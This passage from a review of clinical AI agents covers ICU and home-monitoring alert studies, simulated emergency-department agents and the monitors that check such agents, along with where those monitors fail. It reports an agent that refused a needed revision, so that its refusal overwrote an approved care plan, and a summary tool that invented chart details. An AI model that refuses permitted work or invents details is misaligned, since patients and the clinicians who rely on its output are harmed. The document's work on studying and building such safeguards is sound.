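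The team tested which parts of ICUGuardian mattered by removing them one at a time on the MIMIC-IV stays. Without the hourly update of the patient's state, the share of treatments caught fell from 84 to 52 per cent. When the team replaced the fixed suppression rules with instructions in the prompt, alerts about single values rose from 76 to 237, and the agent caught slightly fewer events. The hourly update therefore seems to help the agent notice problems, and the fixed rules limit repeated alerts better than a prompt does. The first result is less certain because the comparison included only 25 treatments.

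ICUGuardian's alert burden is still substantial. Over the three tasks, it sent 499 alerts in the 50 MIMIC-IV stays, or about three per patient per day. A unit with 20 such patients would receive about 60 a day. The team deliberately favoured stays with reference events, so ordinary patients would probably cause fewer alerts, but a larger share would be false. The system also needs at least 48 model runs per patient per day, since two of its parts run every hour.

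### Missed treatments and alerts that no treatment followed

ICUGuardian missed 13 of the 61 treatments. In seven of these cases, it recorded the abnormality but judged that the patient didn't yet meet the criteria for treatment. For example, it recognised that a patient's blood was clotting poorly but didn't warn of a plasma transfusion, because it found no record of active bleeding. The replay excluded free-text notes, where staff might well have described bleeding. An agent on a ward could ask the nurse whether the patient was bleeding, which would take the nurse about a minute.

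Three other misses came from errors in combining the patient's data or inconsistencies in the alert decision, and two came from unclear reference times or the matching method. The suppression rules seem to have done little harm, since they caused only one miss.

False alarms were more common than misses. Of the 271 treatment alerts, 195 (72 per cent) had no matching eligible treatment. For 128 of those 195, the patient never received the treatment during the stay. A relevant measurement was abnormal at the time of 83 of these 128 alerts, so some may have been reasonable warnings about patients whom clinicians managed in another way. But an abnormal value alone doesn't show that a patient needed treatment, and the record isn't enough to determine which alerts were justified.

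### What physicians thought of the timing

Three intensive-care physicians also reviewed 46 pairs of times: the recorded start of a treatment and the time of an ICUGuardian alert for it. Without knowing which was which, they saw the patient's data up to each time and rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate a warning would have been then. Alert times scored at least 3 (acceptable) in 82.6 per cent of ratings. The median lead time was 4.84 hours.

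These figures describe a favourable selection of alerts. Every pair involved a patient who received the treatment, so the physicians reviewed none of the 128 alerts that were not followed by such treatment. The team also required the two times to be more than an hour apart, which excluded last-minute alerts and probably lengthened the median lead.

The physicians rated the alert times at 3.70 on average and the actual treatment times at 3.49. This difference was the review's main outcome, and it could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.51). The review therefore supports the claim that many alerts came at a reasonable time, but not that ICUGuardian's timing was better than the clinicians'. Alerts can also come too early. The five that came more than 12 hours before treatment averaged 2.73, below the acceptable level.

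Some of the lead time may not exist on a real ward. In two of the three databases, the replay released laboratory results at the time staff took the sample, before clinicians could have seen them. If the laboratory takes 70 minutes, as in the example after surgery, an alert based on a low haemoglobin appears 70 minutes earlier than any agent could raise it in practice. Alerts based on blood pressure don't have this problem.

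The lead times also end when treatment starts, so they don't show whether clinicians had already noticed the problem. ICUGuardian had access to the fluids, drugs and procedures in the record, so it may sometimes have responded to signs that a doctor was already worried, as Epic's first model may have done.

As in any replay, nobody acted on the alerts, so we don't know whether giving a vasopressor earlier would have helped or harmed a patient. On a ward, staff also have to read an alert before they can act on it. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of surgical patients in which staff took a median of more than 100 minutes to acknowledge alerts. That delay would cut the three-hour lead in the invented example to less than an hour and a half.

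### A home-monitoring agent that rates every reading

Outside hospital, patients with heart or lung disease often measure their blood pressure, oxygen and weight at home, and someone has to decide which readings need a response. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, cite a heart-failure trial, TIM-HF2, in which a centre with physicians on duty around the clock reduced deaths by 30 per cent. Earlier trials without such a service had shown no overall benefit. Since round-the-clock physicians are expensive, Kim and colleagues built Sentinel, an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and searches a patient's record before rating each reading:

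- emergency: contact the patient within 60 minutes
- urgent: contact the patient within 24 hours
- monitor: review within 14 days
- not an issue: do nothing

A wrong rating on this scale is a mistimed escalation. Most of the clinicians who rated a weight reading of 72.05 kg from an 87-year-old woman saw no issue. Sentinel found that she had left hospital the day before, took diuretics and normally weighed between about 67 and 69 kg, so she was probably retaining fluid. It rated the reading urgent. Of two physicians who later reviewed the case, one agreed and the other considered it an emergency. A fixed rule for weight gain might have flagged her too, but the agent also had reasons in her record to take the gain seriously.

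The test covered 500 readings from 340 patients. Three of six clinicians rated each reading, and their majority rating served as the reference. They reached a majority on 467 readings.

| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency readings caught (of 104) | 92 (88.5%) | 102 (98.1%) |
| Other readings wrongly flagged (of 363) | 52 (14.3%) | 148 (40.8%) |

Sentinel caught 23 of the 24 emergencies, but it also called 33 other readings emergencies. In the full set of 500, it rated 12.6 per cent as emergencies. At that rate, a service with 1,000 readings a day would have to reach about 126 patients a day, each within an hour, compared with about 51 by the clinicians' ratings. Sentinel took about a minute and a half and cost 34 cents per reading, not counting the staff who make the calls. Underrating a reading was rarer but potentially worse. Sentinel rated 12 of the 104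 urgent or emergency readings as "monitor" or "not an issue", so those patients could have waited two weeks or not been contacted at all.

### Who decided that the agent was right

Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the clinicians' majority did and 38 lower. Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to review the 17 cases in which Sentinel's rating was at least two levels higher, and report that the physicians validated it in 88 to 94 per cent of them. But these percentages include every case in which a physician chose a higher level than the majority, even if that level was below Sentinel's. One physician matched or exceeded Sentinel's rating in 7 of the 17 cases (41 per cent) and the other in 11 (65 per cent). The review is therefore good evidence that the majority had often rated these readings too low, but weaker evidence that Sentinel had rated them correctly.

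The two physicians could also read Sentinel's reasoning and the original ratings, which may have swayed them. No physician reviewed the other 88 high ratings or the 38 low ones. A review limited to cases in which the agent raised the alarm can show that some apparent false alarms were justified, but it cannot find missed emergencies.

All 11 authors list an affiliation with AnsibleHealth, which developed Sentinel and funded the study. The six clinicians whose ratings formed the reference are among the authors. They didn't see Sentinel's ratings, but they may share the company's views on when to call a patient. Kim and colleagues don't name the two physicians who did the later review.

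The reference is also uncertain because all three clinicians gave the same rating for only 43 per cent of readings. They saw a summary of the patient's data on the screen, and each clinician's median time per reading was between 7 and 28 seconds. Kim and colleagues write that Sentinel beat every clinician at catching both emergencies and the broader group of urgent and emergency readings. But in their results, one nurse practitioner caught 95 per cent of the broader group, compared with 91 per cent for Sentinel, though that nurse practitioner recognised only one of eight emergencies.

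Some of Sentinel's high ratings point to problems its developers could fix. It sometimes flagged a normal blood pressure, such as 121/75, because earlier readings had varied widely. In about 15 cases, it gave a higher rating when a patient with complex illnesses had gone weeks without contact from a clinician, although it was instructed not to escalate for that reason alone. Software could put such patients on a routine call list instead of the urgent queue. Staff would still have to call them, but without the time pressure.

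Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel on past readings, so its ratings didn't affect care. Despite its title, *From Days to Minutes* didn't measure how quickly anyone reached a patient.

### Showing how long concern has been rising

An alert shows when a score crosses a threshold, but a clinician may also want to know how long the score has been rising. In April 2026, Subaharan and colleagues used synthetic surgical-ward patients to test ways of showing this. Fixed formulas turn each hour's vital signs, mental state and urine output into a concern score from 0 to 1, and the system escalates at 0.6. A language model writes only the accompanying notes.

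Subaharan and colleagues compared a score based only on the current reading with two that also use previous scores. The simpler of the two gives the current reading a weight of 30 per cent and the previous score 70 per cent. The other adds momentum, so that a rising score tends to keep rising. The largest hourly jump averaged 0.38 for the score based only on the current reading, 0.13 with simple smoothing and 0.22 with momentum. They state that the timing of escalation was not a primary outcome, so the smoother curves do not show that alerts came earlier or were better timed.

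In fact, smoothing can delay an alert. Suppose a stable patient suddenly develops low blood pressure, low oxygen, fast breathing and a fever, and stays that way. Under the team's formulas, the current reading scores 0.8, and the three versions respond as follows:

| Hours after the change | Current reading only | Simple smoothing | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
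| 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The version without memory escalates immediately, the one with momentum an hour later, and the one with simple smoothing after three hours. But a single faulty reading of 0.8 would trigger only the version without memory. A ward could show clinicians the smoothed score and still escalate immediately when a current reading is clearly dangerous. This would avoid the delay for the sickest patients, but staff would have to check some faulty readings.

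## Checking an agent's data and steps while it works

Each case so far led to a specific check, such as repeating an empty search without a code or comparing an agent's plan with the orders it placed. A hospital would need to run many of these checks together as monitors, which are separate from the agent's own reasoning and can flag, block or escalate. The failures a monitor can catch depend mainly on the information it has access to.

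| It watches | It needs to see | It can catch | It acts | It fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data supply | Times, sources and units of records | Stale results, lost records, orders mistaken for doses given | Before the agent reasons | Nobody recorded the time or the event |
| The agent's steps | Searches, orders and their sequence | Skipped searches, treatments never ordered | Before each action | No rule covers the case |
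| The output | The draft, ideally with the chart | Missing warnings, prohibited drugs | Before anyone reads the draft | The draft fits the wrong data |
| The handover | The decision to escalate, and when a clinician opens the case | Missed, late, repeated or unread escalations | At the decision, then until someone responds | Nobody is free to respond |

Freshness limits belong in the first row, and certificates that a search was complete belong in the second. The brittle controller that searched for warning words and the rules that suppress repeated alerts belong in the last.

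### Checks before an action and audits afterwards

Many of an agent's steps are harmless until someone relies on them. If a search goes wrong, software can repeat it. But a drug order, a message to a patient or a discharge can take effect at once, so any check on it has to run before the agent acts.

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* describes a design for agents that follow heart and lung patients through surgery. A clinician has to sign digitally before an agent can write to the record or assign a bed. The software that runs the agent's tools enforces this rule, so it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. The design also includes a log of every tool call, and software can add entries to the log but can't alter them. The log can't stop a wrong order, but a reviewer can use it to work out how the order came about.

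Some problems show up only in an audit. A signature proves that a clinician signed, but only a review of many cases can show that clinicians typically sign two seconds after opening the request. It also may not be clear whether a block was justified until the patient's next results arrive.

Requiring a signature for everything would defeat the purpose. This design requires one even to write a measurement to the record. If each set of observations counted as one entry, an agent that recorded a set every hour for each of 20 patients would need 480 signatures a day. It would make more sense to reserve signatures for actions that are hard to undo, and to audit a sample of the rest.

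### Faults in the data supply

An agent can search a chart perfectly and still miss a result if the chart is a faulty copy. Hospitals often convert records into another format before software uses them, and the conversion can lose or distort information. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does these conversions and checks the output.

Like WARD, the software separates the time of an event from the time its result became available. In one example from MIMIC-IV, staff took a blood sample about 40 hours after admission, and the thyroid and vitamin B12 results became available at 48 hours. If an agent makes a decision at 44 hours, the software withholds both results. Like FHIR, it also keeps ordering, dispensing and giving a drug separate. In another patient's record, the pharmacy dispensed a saline flush and staff later recorded "Not Flushed". Software that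 merged these entries could wrongly report that the patient received the flush.

Yang and colleagues planted 28 faults in converted data, and their 55 checks found all of them. Of these checks, 21 are "cross-layer", meaning they compare the converted data with the original records or with separately stored information about those records. The other 34 checks alone found only 13 of the faults.

Suppose the conversion drops every result from one laboratory. Each remaining record has a valid code, date and unit, so a check of the finished data alone finds no errors. A cross-layer check tests whether every source file that contained records also produced some in the output. A complete-search certificate would not help, because the agent did search the entire faulty copy.

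The team wrote both the faults and the checks, so the perfect score shows that the checks work as intended, but not how many real faults they would miss. Poor data can also pass the checks. On an extract from the University of Colorado, no applicable check failed, although the source lacked an availability time for 99.8 per cent of the timed events. When that time is missing, the software assumes that the information became available when the event happened, and flags the assumption. With data like these, it would have released the thyroid result eight hours early.

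Converting the MIMIC-IV records of about 365,000 patients took roughly eight hours on a large computer. A hospital could run such checks overnight or only on new records, but not on the whole database before each decision.

### What backdated diagnoses did to a prediction model

Yang and colleagues also measured how much errors in timing can matter. They took 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients who had stayed in hospital for at least 72 hours, and trained a simple statistical model to predict which of them would die in hospital or within a day of discharge. About 3 per cent did. The team compared three rules for what the model could use at a given hour:

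- information that was available by then
- events that had happened by then, even if the result came later
- the same kind of record, but with every diagnosis from the stay dated back to admission

The third rule imitates a common shortcut. Many databases list a patient's diagnoses for the whole stay without recording when each one was made, so a conversion program has to assign dates. If it uses the admission date, a complication from day five appears in the chart on day one.

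These are the results for predictions six hours after admission:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Available information | Available information | 0.829 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Backdated diagnoses | 0.965 |
| Backdated diagnoses | Available information | 0.642 |

A developer who made the mistake throughout would report 0.965. On a ward, where tomorrow's diagnoses don't exist yet, the same model would perform more like the third row. It does worse there than the model in the first row because it learned to rely on diagnoses that are missing at six hours. The backdating therefore inflated the test result by 0.323 and also made the model itself worse by 0.188.

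The second rule made little difference. In a fair test, a model trained on event times alone came within 0.012 of one trained on available information. But the model only counted which codes appeared in the record and ignored test values, so a few hours' delay in a potassium result could hardly affect it. A delay matters much more for an agent that has to decide whether to operate before a biopsy report arrives.

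Nobody has yet run this experiment with a clinical agent, and Yang and colleagues list it as future work. An agent in live use can't read results that don't exist yet, so the danger comes from training and testing on past records. A hospital could approve an agent because it did well on charts that already contained the answer. The intensive-care replay that released some laboratory results at the time of the blood draw had a milder version of this fault.

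### Sub-agents that look for missing treatments

An agent with good data may still fail to act on them. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to catch omissions while an agent runs a simulated emergency department. Each six-hour shift is divided into five-minute turns and has 12 patients, four beds and six nurses. The agent is the only doctor, and patients get worse if it doesn't treat them in time.

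The standard agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with a set of clinical tools and a written manual, usually made the right diagnosis but often left out treatment. In the first two hours of the shift, it discharged, admitted or transferred 16 per cent of patients after ordering at most one treatment. In the last two hours, that rose to 57 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues added a library of treatment guides, a second agent that studies what went wrong and rewrites the manual between shifts, and three sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a separate run of the same model with one narrow job. One decides which patient to see next, another forms the diagnosis, and the third looks for tests and treatments that are still missing.

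The team ran ten shifts. The agent that rewrites the manual learned from six of them and never saw the other four. Language models graded the results from 1 to 5:

| | Standard agent, all ten shifts | Asclepius, all ten shifts | Standard agent, four unseen shifts | Asclepius, four unseen shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4.39 | 4.38 | 4.44 | 4.33 |
| Critical actions | 2.94 | 3.67 | 2.90 | 3.54 |
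| Timeliness | 3.34 | 3.79 | 3.38 | 3.69 |
| Where the patient went next | 4.52 | 4.54 | 4.42 | 4.33 |

On the unseen shifts, only the improvement in critical actions was too large to attribute to chance. The gains were similar when four other language models regraded all ten shifts, so the result doesn't depend on one grader, but no clinician graded these runs.

One patient had atrial flutter, a fast abnormal heart rhythm. Both systems diagnosed it correctly. The standard agent ordered fluids and heparin, which prevents clots, but nothing to slow the heart and no long-term drug against clots. The patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153 and the oxygen saturation fell from 95 to 86 per cent. In the other system's run, the treatment sub-agent pointed out both gaps. The main agent ruled out conditions that would make diltiazem dangerous, then gave it to slow the heart and started apixaban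 against clots. The heart slowed and the patient went to cardiology. The standard agent scored 1 for critical actions, and the other system scored 5.

A language model generated the patients' responses, so the recovery isn't evidence of whether the drugs work. The useful result is that the sub-agent caught the omission. Once it had pointed out the gaps, the main agent evidently could choose suitable drugs.

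It's less clear how much the sub-agents contribute. On their own, they raised the score for critical actions from 2.94 to 3.11, which could be chance. On the four unseen shifts, the sub-agents alone matched the full system's average over all four measures (3.97), but on the other six they did slightly worse than the standard agent. Yuan and colleagues ran each version once per shift, so differences like these are hard to interpret. The crudest omission was giving a correctly diagnosed patient no specific treatment. The rewritten manual alone cut the rate of this from 19 to 7 per cent, and the full system cut it to 9 per cent.

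The sub-agents worked better when they could place orders themselves. The critical actions score was 3.67 when they could and 3.41 when they could only advise. Part of the difference arose because the main agent rephrased their advice in words the order system didn't recognise. But a sub-agent that places orders is no longer just a monitor, so something else has to catch the mistake if it orders the wrong drug.

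### Compiling an agent's actions into a plan with fixed checks

Sub-agents are language models and can overlook things too. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, presented by Zheng, Chua and colleagues at a 2026 workshop on biomedical data, proposes building fixed rules into the steps themselves. Software would turn each request into a planned sequence of searches, model calls and checks, and would run only that sequence. It would also log the records and rules behind every claim.

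Their example is a patient whose bowel cancer has spread and carries a mutation in the KRAS gene, which rules out the drug cetuximab. A doctor asks for treatment options. The plan then has four steps:

1. Fetch the genetic report and the medication list, within the agent's access rights.
2. Have the language model draft possible treatments.
3. Compare each treatment with a rule that forbids cetuximab and similar drugs for this mutation.
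4. Replace a forbidden recommendation with a warning, and log it.

Depending on the rule, the software could also refuse outright or ask a clinician to confirm. Some checks, such as those for contraindications, would run however long they took. A clinician could override less strict rules by giving a name and a reason. These overrides would be worth recording, because a rule that clinicians override nine times out of ten probably needs changing.

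Zheng, Chua and colleagues present the paper as a vision and have not built or tested the system. They argue that safety would "hold by construction", but it could only hold for the rules someone has written and the data the plan retrieves. If step 1 fails to find the genetic report, step 3 has no mutation to match, and cetuximab passes. To prevent this, the rule would have to require a KRAS result and block the recommendation if the result is missing.

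Old data could also defeat such rules. Another of their rules forbids the standard dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys if the patient's estimated kidney function is below 30. Without a freshness limit in the plan, last month's result of 45 would pass even if the patient's kidney function had since fallen below 30.

They expect most checks to be quick database lookups that add little to the time the language model takes. They also suggest testing each set of rules on past patients and counting how often it wrongly refuses or permits a treatment. That would give a hospital the numbers it needs, though someone would have to write the rules first and then keep them up to date.

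### Outputs that pass every rule

Checking the finished output is simpler, because it requires no changes to the agent. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested five rule-based checks on the outputs of five language models. The checks cover format, completeness, tool use, whether the model stays within its authority, and whether its answers are consistent. If an output fails, the software prompts the model to repair it.

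How often users receive an output that breaks a rule depends heavily on what the software does when the model can't repair one. When the software withheld the output and sent the case to a clinician, at most 6 per cent of what users received broke a rule, whichever model they used. When no clinician was available and the output went to the user, the rate ranged from 0 to 50 per cent, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well in both conditions, but Qwen 2.5 7B was safe only when a clinician took the cases it couldn't repair.

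The clinician's workload varied just as much between models. The software let through over 99 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's outputs but fewer than half of Qwen's, and the rest would go to clinicians. With 500 requests a day, they would receive fewer than five outputs from Sonnet 4.5 and more than 250 from Qwen.

Advice that follows the rules can still be harmful. In a larger test of 2,935 scenarios based on records from three hospitals, none of the outputs that Llama 3.1 70B delivered broke a rule. One emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the cases blind. Of the 30 outputs that the software had let through, the physician rated 5 as potentially harmful, 2 of them catastrophically. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. If those 30 were typical, about 480 of the roughly 2,880 outputs that passed could have caused harm. With such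 a small sample and a single reviewer, the true number could easily be half or twice that.

The other 20 outputs had failed the checks, and the software had replaced them with a message to consult a provider. The physician considered none of these messages harmful but found that all lacked critical information. The review therefore can't show how many of the blocks were justified. A block also leaves the user without an answer, so someone has to supply one.

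### A second agent that agreed

A language model can look for clinical errors that fixed rules miss. In early 2026, the developer of a medication-review system that uses a model this way logged 31 failures and design gaps found while testing it on invented patients. In the system, six agents using models from different companies prepare a report for a pharmacist. One agent looks for objections to the draft, and software converts its verdict into a rating of green (routine), yellow (caution) or red (urgent).

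One entry in the log concerns an 86-year-old with severe kidney disease who took warfarin and digoxin, a heart drug that is toxic even slightly above the correct dose. The patient's data were badly out of date. The reviewing agent had objected to flaws in earlier drafts, which raised the case's rating. After the developer improved the agent that writes the drafts, the reviewing agent agreed with the draft and the software rated the case green, although the data were just as old.

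The reviewing agent's input apparently included a warning about the age of the data. But the rating depended on whether the agent agreed with the draft, not on whether the patient was in danger, and an agent can rightly approve a good draft about a very sick patient. In another case, a patient had a toxic digoxin level, low potassium, a slow pulse and disturbed vision, and the reviewing agent agreed with the draft in 6 of 16 runs.

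The developer responded with rules that read the patient's record directly. If a patient takes warfarin or digoxin and the record contains a worrying finding, such as an interacting drug, the rating can't be green. If the level is toxic and the patient has symptoms, the rating has to be red. These rules work whatever the agents write, but they cover only those two drugs. At the end of March, one entry still open involved a patient taking neither drug, with 24-day-old results and a dose increase pending. Only the reviewing agent's objection kept that case from being green. Software had correctly calculated how old the results were, but nothing used their age to raise the rating.

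A monitor can also find a problem but fail to pass it on. In another entry, an auditing agent reported several violations in a draft. The parser, a program that extracts the findings from the agent's text, recognised only one type and dropped those about wording that gave orders instead of advice. The next program received an incomplete list and sent the draft to the pharmacist unrevised. These violations were fairly minor, but the same fault could drop a warning about a dangerous drug interaction. The developer added a rule that sends the draft back if the auditing agent's overall verdict is negative, even if nothing on the list requires it.

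The system has 29 fixed checks, 11 of which read the patient's data directly. The developer reports almost no false alarms in 81 runs, but those runs covered four test patients, some of whom had prompted the developer to create the checks.

### When agent and checker share a blind spot

In the warfarin example, agent B's advice followed from the facts it had found, so a checker that reads only the draft can't find the error. Giving the checker the records that agent B retrieved doesn't help, because the antibiotic is missing from those too. The checker has to search the chart itself.

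The effect on a monitor's performance can be large. Suppose an agent makes e errors, a share s of them come from data that the agent and the checker both lack, and the checker catches a share c of the rest. The number that slip through is

e × [s + (1 − s)(1 − c)]

A checker might catch 80 per cent of an agent's reasoning errors but none of the errors that come from data the two share. If the agent makes 10 errors, all in reasoning, the checker misses 2. If 5 of the 10 come from shared data, it misses 6, and even a checker that caught every reasoning error would miss 5. A developer who tested the checker only on reasoning errors would expect it to catch 80 per cent of all errors, but in the second case it would catch only 40 per cent.

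Sharing a model causes a similar problem. The sub-agents in Asclepius use the same model as the main agent, and their instructions add no medical knowledge. They can catch a treatment that the main agent left out, but probably not if the shared model has no knowledge of it. Using models from different companies reduces this risk, but it didn't prevent the agreement on toxic digoxin in the medication-review system.

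The evidence on adding more AI checkers is mixed. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), which arranges them in layers, beat the strongest comparison systems on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. Wu and colleagues also tried adding a critic, a model that predicts which outputs need attention, but it brought no benefit beyond their rules. Its AUC was 0.63, below their target of 0.70. A checker that uses a different source of information, such as a fresh search or the time of the blood draw, seems more useful than another that reads the same text.

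### Watching the handover

Most of these monitors send difficult cases to a clinician, but hardly any follow the case after that. Wu and colleagues count an output as safely handled once the software has withheld it. No clinician received the cases during the test, so the low violation rates don't show whether anyone would have responded in time.

A monitor for this stage needs a deadline for each level of urgency, the time at which someone opens the case, and a list of who is on duty. If an urgent case has a one-hour deadline and nobody has opened it after 30 minutes, the monitor could page a second clinician. This is easy to build and doesn't depend on any model's judgement, but clinicians will get more pages, and it can't help when everyone on duty is busy. The handover should also include the agent's draft, the check that failed and the age of the main results, so the clinician doesn't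 have to start from nothing.

### False blocks, delay and extra work

Monitors that are each accurate can still be a nuisance in combination. If five checks each wrongly block 2 per cent of cases, independently of one another, together they wrongly block almost 10 per cent, and staff have to deal with each of those cases.

A false alarm can also damage good work. In the medication-review system, a parser once added technical messages to the list of violations, so the software sent the draft back for revision although there was nothing to revise. The agent refused, and the software overwrote an approved care plan of about 91,000 characters with the refusal. The developer has since added a check that restores the previous draft if a revision is less than half as long.

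Monitoring also takes time. Asclepius made 21 per cent more model calls than the standard agent and needed 118 minutes per shift instead of 78. Its timeliness scores don't include this delay because the simulated clock stops while the agent computes. The extra 40 minutes come to about half a minute for each of the shift's 72 turns, which an emergency department could probably tolerate. The delays from repeated revisions are harder to accept. When an agent in the medication-review system left out one of a patient's ten drugs, the corrections stretched a review from about 12 minutes to 41. The developer now gives the agent a complete list of the drugs before it starts, which avoids these corrections.

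None of these studies compared patient outcomes with and without a monitor. The closest evidence that Zheng, Chua and colleagues cite is a randomised trial from 2024, in which staff gave fewer high-risk drug combinations after their intensive-care units switched to drug-interaction alerts tailored to their patients. Clinicians override about 90 per cent of untailored alerts. The trial tested alerts about clinicians' prescribing, not monitors of an AI agent, but it suggests that a hospital gains more from a few relevant checks than from many general ones.

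## What hospital use has shown so far

Most published results from live care concern tools that summarise a chart or comment on a clinician's plan. These tools are simpler than the agents tested in the benchmarks.

### A summary tool that used 5.8 per cent of the notes

In a medRxiv preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a generative AI tool in Epic's EHR, at a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used, on average, 5.8 per cent of the available notes.

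For a patient with 500 notes, that would be 29. This percentage differs from recall in FHIR-AgentBench because it counts all notes, not just the ones that matter. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so 29 notes could contain nearly everything a doctor needs if they are chosen well, but a poor selection could leave out the antibiotic from Friday's visit. To find out which is more common, someone would have to list the facts each summary should contain and count the missing ones.

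An earlier Epic tool shows why such software may use so little of a chart. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes its use at UC San Diego Health. The tool selected only discharge summaries and physicians' notes from the emergency department and outpatient clinics. Its input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Current models can read far more, so the length limit matters less now, but a filter by note type would still exclude nurses' and pharmacists' notes.

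IP Insights produces a summary when a clinician asks for one, and seems to be neither an agent nor a chat assistant. Nothing in Yesil Science's account suggests that it chooses further searches, places orders or calls anyone, so the study is relevant to incomplete retrieval and invented details but not to escalation. An agent might do better than this tool because it could search again for what is missing, but it might also do more damage by acting on an invented detail before a clinician noticed it.

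Bodanki and colleagues split the summaries into single statements and built an AI agent to flag the invented ones. They developed the agent on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95 per cent of 295 statements. In the remaining 671 summaries, the agent flagged 11.79 per cent of 40,452 statements, or about seven per summary.

The rate is reported to two decimal places, but the true rate is less certain than that. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine statements, about 3 per cent. If the detector was wrong equally often in the larger set, and always in the same direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 15 per cent. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector performs on unusual patients. If the detector overlooked a note, it could flag a true statement as invented, so an incomplete search could distort the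 check as well as the summary. Yesil Science gives no figures on how serious the invented details were or whether any of them affected a patient.

The tool was also inconsistent. Only 37.9 per cent of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning. Assuming the chart had not changed between the two requests, two doctors requesting a summary of the same patient would often have received different information. A hospital that wants to investigate an error later has to store the summary the doctor saw, because running the tool again may not reproduce it.

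Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8 per cent found the tool easy to use, but fewer than half (45.9 per cent) felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. That second figure seems too high given that about one statement in eight was flagged as invented, although Yesil Science treats the figure as a sign of mistrust.

### Drafts that doctors check before using them

MedAgentBrief, a system at Stanford, comes closer to an agent. TechTarget describes it as an agentic workflow, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays every night. In a 10-week pilot, 11 hospital physicians received the drafts by secure email and decided whether to use them. The pilot linked the drafts to low potential for harm, less burnout and modest time savings.

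Physicians used AI-generated text in their final notes for 57 per cent of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The article lists missing details as the main remaining concern.

Stanford University (2026) reports a case in which the system corrected a human omission. Its draft drew a physician's attention to a patient's anaemia, which wasn't central to the hospital stay but which the patient's primary care team needed to know about. The physician, Liang, did not save much time but learned of things she had not been fully aware of. She found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge.

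With these patients, a physician is also least able to notice what a draft leaves out. A doctor who has cared for someone for two weeks would notice that the summary omits the anaemia, but one who arrived yesterday might not. Software could list the patient's abnormal results and active diagnoses that the draft doesn't mention. The list would take a minute or two to read, and most of it would probably be unimportant.

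A pilot at NYU Langone suggests that doctors may check a draft less carefully when it reads well. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on 100 general medicine admissions in which the hospital tried a generative AI tool in Epic's EHR. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of those written by physicians, but the attending physicians who reviewed them found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated summaries. Because of those inaccuracies, the lower rate of editing suggests that residents read the AI drafts less critically, not that the drafts were better.

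Evidence about one tool can also soon become outdated. Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for about six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 because the hospital's EHR supplier was about to introduce a similar tool. The pilot's safety results may not apply to the replacement, which could select different notes or use a different model.

### When AI Consult interrupts a clinician

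The most thoroughly tested of these systems comments on a clinician's decisions during the visit. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check the work of its clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of training and a year's internship. In Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the developers describe how it works. Each time a clinical officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours:

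- green: no concerns
- yellow: moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to view
- red: a safety-critical problem, which the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing

Fixed events start AI Consult and it doesn't choose its own searches, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. It also "escalates" only to the clinician already treating the patient, who can overrule it.

Getting the timing right took several attempts. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. If the check ran earlier, it might comment on an unfinished note. In one version, acknowledging a red alert started another check while the clinician was still typing, which could cause a series of inappropriate pop-ups.

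Other problems appeared only in live use. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it slowed so much that its responses came too late to be useful. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even an instant alert would have been late. A replay of finished records would probably have missed this, because a finished record might not show that the patient had already left.

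Penda also measured how often the final check in a visit was still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. For comparison, the tool also ran for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts, so those clinicians were largely not acting on them. The rate fell substantially after Penda coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues, but this took a good deal of staff time. The measure is also imperfect, because a clinician might be able to clear an alert by rewriting the note without changing the treatment.

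The study covered 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of 5,666 visits:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10% | 27.8 |
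| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

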